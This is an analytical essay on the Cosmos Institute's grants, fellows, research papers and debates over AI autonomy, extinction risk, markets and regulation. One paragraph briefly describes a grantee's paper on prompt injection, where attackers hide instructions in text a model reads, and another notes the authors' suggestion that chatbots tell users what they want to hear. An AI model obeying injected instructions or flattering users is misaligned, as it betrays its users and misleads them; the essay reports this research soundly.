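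### Chatbots and deliberative polls

Paul de Font-Reaulx used his grant to study when an AI system's influence on people's opinions is acceptable. According to the Cosmos Institute, the work inspired him to co-found Sophron Research, a nonprofit that evaluates AI.

People who disagree about politics will also disagree about which changes of mind are improvements. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) try to get around this by borrowing a standard from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them argue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. If a chatbot moves opinion in the same direction as such a poll, the researchers count that as a first sign that its influence is legitimate.

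The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The topics covered 65 proposals from four earlier polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting rules and chatbots. Three-quarters of participants were assigned to discuss their topic with the model, which they did for ten minutes on average. The rest chatted with it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

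About 44 percent of the people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. The average shift on a proposal tended to be in the same direction as in the original poll (p = 0.02 for the political questions and p = 0.01 for the chatbot questions). The travel group showed no such pattern. The six models had nearly the same effect, even though participants liked some of them much more than others.

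But the chatbots didn't bring the parties closer together. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the original polls but hardly moved after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than people with opposing views would, though they did not test this. The overall spread of opinion grew slightly. McCord expects people's paths to spread out when a machine helps them think for themselves, so he might welcome this, but the evidence is weak because the increase was not clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07).

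The argument is weakest where it draws conclusions about autonomy from the direction of influence. A chatbot that flattered or frightened everyone toward the poll's result would score as well on this benchmark as one that gave them good reasons. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots and polls may change minds in different ways, and they don't want developers to train models to match the polls. They also note that experts had to choose the briefing materials, that all the data are American, and that the polls will go out of date.

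The result is still a little awkward for the institute. The six models were ordinary commercial ones, lightly prompted to act as discussion partners, and they moved opinion in roughly the same direction as organized deliberation does. McCord could reply that he worries about years of dependence, which a ten-minute chat can't test.

Another grantee's paper, accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is about prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a model reads. The Cosmos Institute says she traced the weakness to a flaw in how models distinguish roles, such as those of the user and the model itself. She also won an OpenAI contest for finding flaws in its models. Her research is useful but only loosely connected to human autonomy.

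### The fellows and Qiu's work on belief

According to Cosmos Institute's *Research & Fellowships*, the Cosmos Fellowship lasts up to a year, with a possible extension, and typically pays $75,000 a year plus travel and computing. A full-year award is worth as much as seven or eight $10,000 grants. Earlier fellows include research leads from OpenAI and Google, bloggers, and graduates in computer science and philosophy. Ryan Kearns worked on the Oxford lab's study of fallacies in language models, and Gavin Leech wrote an overview of progress in AI and its technical risks. Koralus and his Oxford colleague Vincent Wang-Maścianica hold a separate senior fellowship. A committee from the institute's community chooses the senior fellows from confidential nominations, according to Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Senior Research Fellowship*.

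Tianyi Alex Qiu, a current fellow, built ProgressGym, an open-source framework for studying moral progress in AI systems. The institute says more than 20,000 researchers have downloaded it. In 2025 he won a truth-seeking grant to train models that don't get locked into their beliefs, and he co-wrote a paper on how to measure the problem.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, start from a rule about rational belief. If you already know that thinking longer will make you surer of rain tomorrow, you should be surer now. A rational person's next change of mind should therefore be unpredictable from the opinion that person holds today. To see whether language models follow the rule, the researchers had a second model read the reasoning and rate the belief it expressed, from 0 to 1, at successive points. They then fitted a line:

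change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

A positive M means a model tends to move further toward whatever it already favored. If M is 0.1, a model that starts at 0.9 moves up 0.04 more than one that starts at 0.5.

The researchers tested six models with three system prompts on forecasting questions, arguments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions about which scientific papers to accept. When a model reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 setups. M averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for the Reddit arguments, which often turn on values. Telling models to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, M was never significantly different from zero, but the drift persisted in most debates about scientific papers.

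Higher scores were associated with worse forecasts, though He and colleagues did not establish the same link for decisions about papers. Some of the drift may reflect style, since a model that hedges in its first sentence and commits in its last would also get a positive score. But the poor forecasts suggest that the added confidence was often undeserved. The researchers tested models from 2024 and early 2025 and did not systematically study models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

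Qiu's fellowship project is to make models coherent, so that they can find contradictions in their own reasoning and help users do the same with their beliefs. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, connect the idea to John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", the state people reach by revising their principles and their judgments about cases until the two agree. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to all of them together:

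log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ given a₁) + … + log P(aₙ given all earlier answers)

Answers that make one another more likely raise the total.

In one experiment, a small, one-billion-parameter model answered 100 grade-school math problems. In each of 40 rounds, the researchers showed it about a quarter of its own answers as examples, without telling it which were right, and had it redo the rest. Over 100 runs, average accuracy rose from 24.86 to 35.58 percent, and on 200 separate problems it rose from roughly 30 to 40 percent. When the researchers kept 85 percent of the answers in each round, accuracy on the original problems rose by less than three percentage points.

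The method may mostly draw out ability the model already has. Meta, which made the model, reports that it scored 44.4 percent on the same benchmark, though with different prompts. Qiu and colleagues also prove that their approach gives the best worst-case guarantee of a certain kind, but they note that this doesn't show it beats other methods in practice.

A conspiracy theory can be coherent too. Qiu and colleagues answer that a model's training on so much text already makes most coherent falsehoods improbable. This answer works better for arithmetic than for morals, because the text may be badly wrong about morals. They mention slavery, whose defenders' views conflicted with the idea of universal rights. But a slaveholder could have removed the contradiction by rejecting universal rights, so coherence alone doesn't explain why giving up slavery was progress.

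### The Institute for Decentralized AI

Samuele Marro, the first "incubation fellow", used his fellowship to launch the Institute for Decentralized AI in September 2025, according to Cosmos Institute's *New Decentralized AI Project and Philosophy x Entrepreneurship Series (Sept 2025)* (2025). It offered five paid visiting posts, four at Oxford and one at Stanford, for research on the security of decentralized AI.

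Marro's Institute for Decentralized AI made the case for the project in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Come to Oxford Stanford to work on decentralized AI security*. It argues that a few companies control the most advanced AI, and that spreading data, computing power, governance and benefits among many parties would make that power harder to abuse. Sharing governance alone would not be enough, since whoever owned all the computers could still overrule everyone else. The institute also argues that AI agents from many organizations already meet on the internet, and that security for these networks has to work without a central overseer because the agents' owners have little reason to accept one. It concedes that decentralized systems create openings for misuse, for example by users who hack or bribe their way to control.

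The money comes from the AI Safety Fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the project among 11 that together received more than $5 million. The fund's backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jaan Tallinn, a longtime donor to work on existential risk, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. So companies whose power the project hopes to disperse are helping to pay for it, as is a donor from the camp that McCord set out to oppose. This needn't compromise the research, because an independent body awards the grants, but it suggests that the camps are less separate in practice than in McCord's essay.

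### Donors and the investment arm

The Cosmos Institute says it is funded by philanthropic donations, but its call for applications doesn't name the donors. FIRE helps pay for the truth-seeking awards. The Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants* describes a third scheme, in which the organization works with the Institute for Humane Studies, a classical-liberal academic charity, to cover scholars' spending on AI tools, typically less than $5,000 per scholar. At the usual rates, the 80 grants of 2026 would cost between $80,000 and $800,000 in total.

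Other funders often share the cost of a project, which makes it hard to know how much of a result to credit to Cosmos. Hewitt and colleagues also had money from the Future of Life Foundation and the Institute for Humane Studies, and He and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder associated with effective altruism, alongside Cosmos.

*Introducing Cosmos*, by founding member Johnathan Bi, describes a separate for-profit company, Cosmos Holdings, which incubates and invests in startups. Bi also received one of the first Cosmos grants, for lectures on the Great Books. He invites founders to approach him for investment but names no company that Holdings has backed. The charity pays for scores of prototypes, so it gets an early look at promising founders, which could benefit Holdings. If Holdings ever invested in a grantee's company, both organizations would have good reason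 to disclose it, because charitable gifts would have helped produce a private return.

### Evidence of effects

The grants have produced working prototypes. The Cosmos Institute highlights six past projects. One of them, Priori, shows users the hidden choices in an AI answer, such as its tone and the values it assumes, and lets users change them. Another, Thought Refractor, turns a text into diagrams, tables and timelines. The institute chose these six from more than 100 earlier projects, so they don't show how many grantees finished what they proposed.

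Several projects have also led to published research. The Association for Computational Linguistics accepted a paper on Brandon Duderstadt's TLM-1 for its 2026 conference. This language model predicts when a document was written and can track changes in word meanings, such as the shift of "cell" from biology toward technology. Morris published her work on the social side of learning at education conferences and made it part of her doctorate. Neither project tested whether an AI tool improves its users' judgment.

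There is less evidence that people use the products. Cheng-Wei Hu built a startup, Wondering, on Thought Refractor, and its app reached number two on Product Hunt, a site where people vote for new products. The ranking shows a burst of interest, but not that people kept using the app or learned more with it. Kasey Klimes wrote a retrospective on Campus, his tool for learning through projects, and has since started a different company. The Cosmos Institute says that medical trials have used research it backed, but its announcement includes no results from the trials.

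In its accounts of the program, the institute cites no measured gain in users' judgment and no outside evaluation. The first such measurement may come from a study of Priori. The tool's developer has accepted a Cosmos Fellowship and is studying its effects on autonomy with Cathy Fang, another grantee, who led a randomized trial of chatbots' psychological and social effects on users. People might enjoy Priori's controls and still accept the same answers as before, so the study will need to record what they decide as well as how free they feel.

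## How the institute's position developed in 2025 and 2026

McCord's founding essay described two camps and rejected both. Over the next two years he described more camps and the kind of technologist he wanted instead, and he spoke more often about people who willingly hand their decisions to AI. The institute also published other writers, some of whom engaged with the two camps' arguments more closely than he had.

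### From two camps to four

In December 2024 McCord was a guest on *American Optimist*, the investor Joe Lonsdale's podcast. According to the episode notes for *What Can Aristotle Teach Us About AI?*, he divided the debate among doomsayers, accelerationists, regulators and techno-authoritarians. This improved on the founding essay, which had no obvious place for someone who wants ordinary rules for AI without expecting extinction, or for a government that uses AI to control its citizens.

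McCord complains that regulators make things worse. In his 2026 answers to Cosmos Institute readers, he calls the European Union's AI Act a case of "doctor-induced illness" because, he says, only the largest companies can afford to comply and the act does almost nothing about the risks. He would rather influence what people build, fund and teach.

He doesn't always distinguish between the camps, though. In *How Can We Develop AI That Helps, Rather Than Harms, People?* (2025), an article for The Spectator, he says doomsayers want strict controls and even pauses that would "forfeit progress while inviting tyranny". A permanent world authority over AI might well become tyrannical, but a one-year halt to training the largest models is a much smaller step, and opposing it requires a separate argument.

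McCord set out the position at greater length in *AI: Standing at the Crossroads*, a 2025 paper for the Alliance for Responsible Citizenship, an international conservative forum. According to the forum's summary, he argues that the West inherited several ideas of the good life, including the heroic ideal, the Greek life of reason and the Biblical life of family and devotion, and that liberalism grew out of the tension among them. He thinks both AI camps would narrow this range, and he compares their reductionism to Soviet Marxism. He also says that the older traditions all affirm the individual's sovereignty in pursuing excellence, which is hard to reconcile with the Bible's praise of Abraham for obeying God.

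The paper also warns that the habits and tools people use to save mental effort can make them dependent. By the fall of 2025 this was McCord's main theme. In the McCord and Green interview, Green asked him about existential risk just after Yoshua Bengio and other researchers had called for "red lines" on AI. McCord compared the awe some AI pioneers feel at their own creation to Oppenheimer's, called both camps reductionist and moved on to autonomy. He addressed the researchers' state of mind more than their reasons, an approach RobertM had objected to a year earlier.

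Bi, who runs Cosmos with McCord, put the point more bluntly when introducing an interview with McCord, writing that the "real risk of AI isn't extinction" but people becoming "mindless sheep". McCord was more careful in 2026, when he told the institute's readers that nobody can take the safety of superintelligent AI for granted, and that he would trust such systems only if people could still correct them, challenge them and refuse their advice. He still worries most about the loss of human judgment, but his first condition, that people can correct the system, is also one of safety researchers' main goals. They disagree with him more about how hard it will be to achieve than about whether it matters.

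### The philosopher-builder

In the Cosmos Institute's *The Philosopher-Builder* (July 2025), McCord and Kushal Kansagra describe the person who is supposed to follow the third way. They argue that a builder's first duty is to decide what to build for, and that builders who skip this question still assume an answer to it. For example, a team that trains a model to maximize users' ratings has assumed that what people want right now is good for them, while a team that maximizes "utility" has assumed that all human goods can be measured on a single scale.

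Their example is Benjamin Franklin. He believed that clergy and aristocrats should not control access to knowledge, so he founded a subscription library where ordinary people could pool their money for books. The modern equivalent might be a tutoring system that raises test scores quickly to leave students more time for inquiry.

McCord and Kansagra also think moral clarity is good for business. Substack lets writers take their subscriber lists elsewhere, and Bloomberg's ugly, crowded terminal sells because traders will pay for better decisions. Both companies show that products that protect users' autonomy can make money. But many companies have grown rich by holding people's attention, so a founder who wants to protect autonomy may have to give up some profit.

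In Big Think's *Will AI erode human autonomy, or help us preserve it?*, a video produced with the institute, McCord contrasts the philosopher-builder with Plato's philosopher-king, who discovers the truth and rules by it. A superintelligent AI could be such a king. Philosopher-builders would each have only "a sliver of the truth" and contribute it through separate products. But he also describes builders as creating the operating system for human civilization, and only a handful of companies train the most capable models. An entrepreneur who builds an app on one of those models has to work with whatever values its developer gave it.

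### The essay on P(doom)

The institute took up the probability of extinction in February 2026 with *Not Even Wrong*, by Harry Law, one of its regular writers. Law points out that estimates of this probability, or P(doom), differ widely. Yudkowsky puts it at 95 percent or more, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 percent, and Andreessen at zero. Law says that if cardiologists disagreed this much about the same heart scans, we would doubt the cardiologists.

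Law's main objection is that no observations can correct these numbers. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six, and anyone could check his sums against the records. There are no such records for human extinction, and a forecaster also has to decide what kind of event it would be. "A new technology going wrong" and "a catastrophe for a whole species" suggest different probabilities, and Law sees no principled way to choose between them. A good record on elections and ceasefires doesn't help much, because those are short-range questions with many precedents.

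Law adds that no outcome could prove an estimate of 30 percent wrong. If humanity survives, the forecaster can point to the other 70 percent. He uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where they can't, and argues that P(doom) makes uncertainty look like risk. People then treat the number as a casual guess when someone challenges it but as a serious input when they decide where to spend money.

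Law doesn't conclude that people should ignore AI risk. He praises safety researchers for making claims that can be proven wrong, such as a prediction that a certain kind of training will make a model deceptive. His objection is only that no one has a tested model for turning such findings into a probability of extinction.

The best reply is that people often estimate the chance of unprecedented events by looking at how they would happen. Engineers designing a new type of reactor have no record of its accidents, so they study how often pumps and valves fail and which combinations of failures would release radiation. An AI forecaster can ask how likely companies are to build systems far more capable than people, how likely such a system is to have goals that conflict with ours, and how likely people are to fail to stop it. If the answers are 80, 30 and 20 percent, the chance of disaster by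 this route is about 5 percent. If the last two answers are both 50 percent, the chance is 20 percent. The method shows where two forecasters disagree and which research might change their estimates. It doesn't make those estimates reliable, because people know far less about the goals of future AI than engineers know about valves.

Law also overstates the case when he says that no outcome could help decide between two estimates, because humanity's survival would be evidence against a very high estimate of extinction risk. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2050 a 95 percent chance and another gives it 50 percent. If humanity survives past 2050, the second person will have given that outcome ten times the probability the first did, which is a good reason to trust the second person more. Survival would be much weaker evidence for choosing between estimates of 10 and 20 percent, and if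 humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to compare the estimates.

People also have to act before the evidence is in. A government that spends nothing on AI safety is treating the risk as small, even if it never states a number. Law suggests that institutions can fund a range of approaches, set thresholds for observable harm and require milestones before committing more money, as they do for pandemics. This is sensible, but it doesn't determine how large the budget should be, and Law concedes that individual safety findings don't either. Somebody has to judge roughly how likely the disaster is, and others can criticize that judgment more easily if it is stated as a range.

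Law's warning about precision still holds despite these replies. An average of 14 percent from surveyed researchers should not determine a budget, and a forecaster who says 15 percent should usually give a wide range and explain it instead. But Law's essay gives no reason to think the risk is low. If nobody can calculate the probability of extinction, nobody can show by calculation that it is low enough to rank extinction below loneliness and propaganda as a concern, so the gap RobertM found in McCord's founding essay remains.

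### Automation and the planned economy

The institute has also published criticism of the accelerationists. In October 2025 it ran *Technocalvinism*, a guest post in which Luke Drago, co-founder of the startup Workshop Labs, attacks Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. Mechanize argues that societies develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, so full automation will come and the only choice is whether to help it along. Drago compares this argument to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before they are born. He thinks the argument gives engineers an excuse for building things they expect to do harm.

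Drago offers several counterexamples. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. Solar and wind power became competitive because governments and investors supported them through years of losses. AI arrived early partly because donors pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI without expecting a return. He also asks why Mechanize recruits talented engineers if the result is certain.

The wheel is Drago's weakest example. He accepts that doing without it probably held the Aztecs back, and Mechanize could reply that competition eventually punishes any society that declines a useful technology. Renewable energy is better evidence, because people saw the harm fossil fuels caused and deliberately made renewables cheap enough to compete with them. This took decades, and Drago admits that AI may allow much less time.

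Drago wants builders to favor AI that helps people do their jobs over AI that replaces them. For example, each person could have a model that is trained on their own knowledge and acts only for them. Workshop Labs is building this, so Drago has a commercial interest in the argument. His argument also relied on AI agents being fairly poor in 2025. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 458* that by early 2026 some of his colleagues at Anthropic had stopped writing code and were managing AI systems that wrote it for them. They still had jobs, but it had become harder to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that replaces them.

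In March 2026 the institute published Alex Chalmers's essay *AI won't fix central planning*, which is aimed at people who think a powerful enough computer could run an economy better than markets do. The Polish economist Oskar Lange once called the market a computing device from before the electronic age. He believed that planners were held back by slow calculation.

Chalmers makes two arguments against this, and the second is much stronger. The first is that some knowledge can't be written down. A bank manager who has known a borrower for years can sense from his posture and the rhythm of his speech that something is wrong. An AI system could train on recordings of such meetings, but someone would already have decided what to record. Chalmers thinks such a system would fail to detect when its categories stopped fitting the situation. A reader of the Cosmos Institute replied that predictions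 about what AI can't do "have not had a great decade", and it would be risky to rest a defense of markets on the limits of current models.

The second argument, which doesn't depend on those limits, is that a product can help create the demand for it. When Sony was developing the Walkman, its surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched it anyway in 1979, and people discovered that they wanted one. Before the launch, there was no fact about that demand for a computer to find. On this view, prices come from many people making bets and finding out whether they were right. A superintelligent planner would still need some way to place such bets, which is the point of the phrase "even superintelligence needs a price" in the essay's subtitle.

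Chalmers's argument is a good one for keeping markets, but it doesn't show that humans must be the ones trading in them. Clark predicts that companies run entirely by AI will be earning tens of millions of dollars by November 2027. An economy of such companies could have prices, bets and constant discovery while most people had little part in it. McCord originally criticized the accelerationists for keeping the market and forgetting the person, and Chalmers's argument doesn't resolve that problem.

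### Jack Clark at Oxford

On May 20, 2026, Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and one of the institute's founding fellows, gave the second annual lecture that the institute runs with the Oxford lab. The Cosmos Institute's *The 2026 Cosmos Lecture* (2026) had advertised the title as "Change is inevitable. Autonomy is not."

Much of what Clark said in the lecture is common in the safety camp. He said there are plausible scenarios in which AI kills everyone, and that thinking the technology carries no risk would be "an act of hubris or insanity". He expects that AI may be able to build its own successors within two years. He said it would probably be good if the world could slow development "elegantly" to gain time. But he sees companies and countries racing one another instead of coordinating a global slowdown, so he urged his audience to prepare for the technology to succeed.

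Clark based his account of autonomy on his own experience. He gave an AI system the archive of the AI research newsletter he has written for ten years, had it collect data from the papers he had covered and draw graphs, and then saved the process as a skill the system could repeat. Work that once took him weeks now takes minutes. He believes this makes him more self-directed because the taste behind it is his own. He also predicted that by April 2027 he would make "massive changes" to his career, mostly through discussions with an AI system. McCord is content to let machines navigate for him but wants people to deliberate about their own ends, and a career change is a clear example of a decision about ends.

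In a conversation afterwards, published by the Cosmos Institute, McCord asked Clark about a group of 13-year-old boys who had vowed, at first as a joke, to "live by the Claude and die by the Claude", letting Anthropic's chatbot direct their day. Clark said this was clearly a problem. He could judge Claude's advice about his father, for instance, because he had already written about the relationship at length. People who work out what they think only by talking to an AI system have no such check. He suggested that the system could sometimes encourage them to talk to someone else, which would also be a nudge, but he found it frightening to have to decide when.

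McCord then raised an old warning from Clark's newsletter that he had used in his 2025 paper. Clark had written that the more seriously people take the arguments for AI safety, the more willing they become to defend drastic measures, even physical attacks. Clark replied that he now saw the world as more resilient and harder to change with a single dramatic act, and that he now preferred many overlapping safety measures. He still believes the danger could be extreme, but he has moved closer to McCord on how to address it.

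### Fellows from the AI companies

In June 2026 the institute announced a research group on autonomy, truth-seeking and decentralization. *Introducing the Cosmos Research Group* names eight new senior fellows, five of whom work for leading AI developers. Séb Krier and Julia Haas are at Google DeepMind, Houda Nait El Barj is at OpenAI, Matthew Botvinick is at Anthropic, and Ben Bariach leads work on safety and alignment at Microsoft Superintelligence. The other three are academics: the philosopher Harvey Lederman, Seth Lazar and the political economist Andrew Hall, who measures whether AI systems help users with authoritarian requests.

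The case for these appointments rests on a weakness in the philosopher-builder idea. If a few companies decide how the most capable models behave, an institute that wants to change those models needs to talk to the people who make them. Botvinick works on AI and the rule of law, and Nait El Barj works on systems that adapt to their users over time. A good argument about dependence could affect a product faster through Nait El Barj than through a hundred small prototypes.

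The companies also have data that the institute lacks. At Oxford, McCord asked Clark whether Claude makes people better thinkers when they are not using it. Clark said that Claude had interviewed 80,000 users about their hopes and fears for one project. He thought the conversations had probably done them good, but Anthropic hadn't measured the effect. An experiment that followed users for a year and tested their judgment without AI would help the institute more than another lecture. Clark said that Anthropic wants to share more data and let outsiders run experiments with it, so McCord could ask for such a study.

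The institute may become reluctant to criticize companies whose employees help set its research agenda. It hasn't avoided such criticism so far. McCord uses Claude as his standard example of dependence, and Law published an essay called "The Last Temptation of Claude" three months before Clark's lecture. But criticizing how people use a chatbot is easier than saying that a company should delay a model or give up some of its power. Decentralization will be the hardest subject for the institute to press, because all four companies would lose influence if the institute succeeded.

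The announcement doesn't mention pay or rules about conflicts of interest. The institute could reasonably adopt a written rule that lets fellows advise on research but not decide what it publishes about their employers. On balance, the access seems worth having if it leads to evidence outsiders can check. If it leads only to talks and introductions, the companies will gain a philosophical reputation without doing much to earn it.

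### Pauses and limits

In 2024 McCord called a pause in AI development unwise, and impossible in an open society. Clark's lecture supports only part of that. He sees no coordinated slowdown under way and describes rivalry among companies and countries as the obstacle, but he thinks a well-managed slowdown would probably be good.

Rivalry makes a slowdown hard to arrange, but rivals can sometimes agree to limits that none of them would accept alone. AI companies would have to settle what to measure and how to check one another, and such an agreement could easily fail. These obstacles make a slowdown difficult, but McCord makes a stronger claim. Drago's essay also counts against that claim, because if scarce talent and deliberate investment can speed up one technology ahead of another, the people who supply them can also slow one down.

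The institute's principles offer reasons both for and against such limits. McCord wrote in 2026 that he opposes a single global regime for AI. He also worries about rules that only the biggest companies can afford to follow, and limits written by those companies could easily keep smaller rivals out. But an agreement among companies would not create a world state, and it could leave existing AI in use while researchers test the next system. That would suit McCord's preference for reforms that let people learn as they go, and it is close to Law's advice to demand observable milestones before committing further.

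McCord could accept limits that rise as companies show their safeguards work and still object to a general pause. But he would have to say who should check the safeguards. Leaving it to the companies would keep power concentrated in their hands, while giving the job to a government would require the kind of regulator he has so far distrusted.
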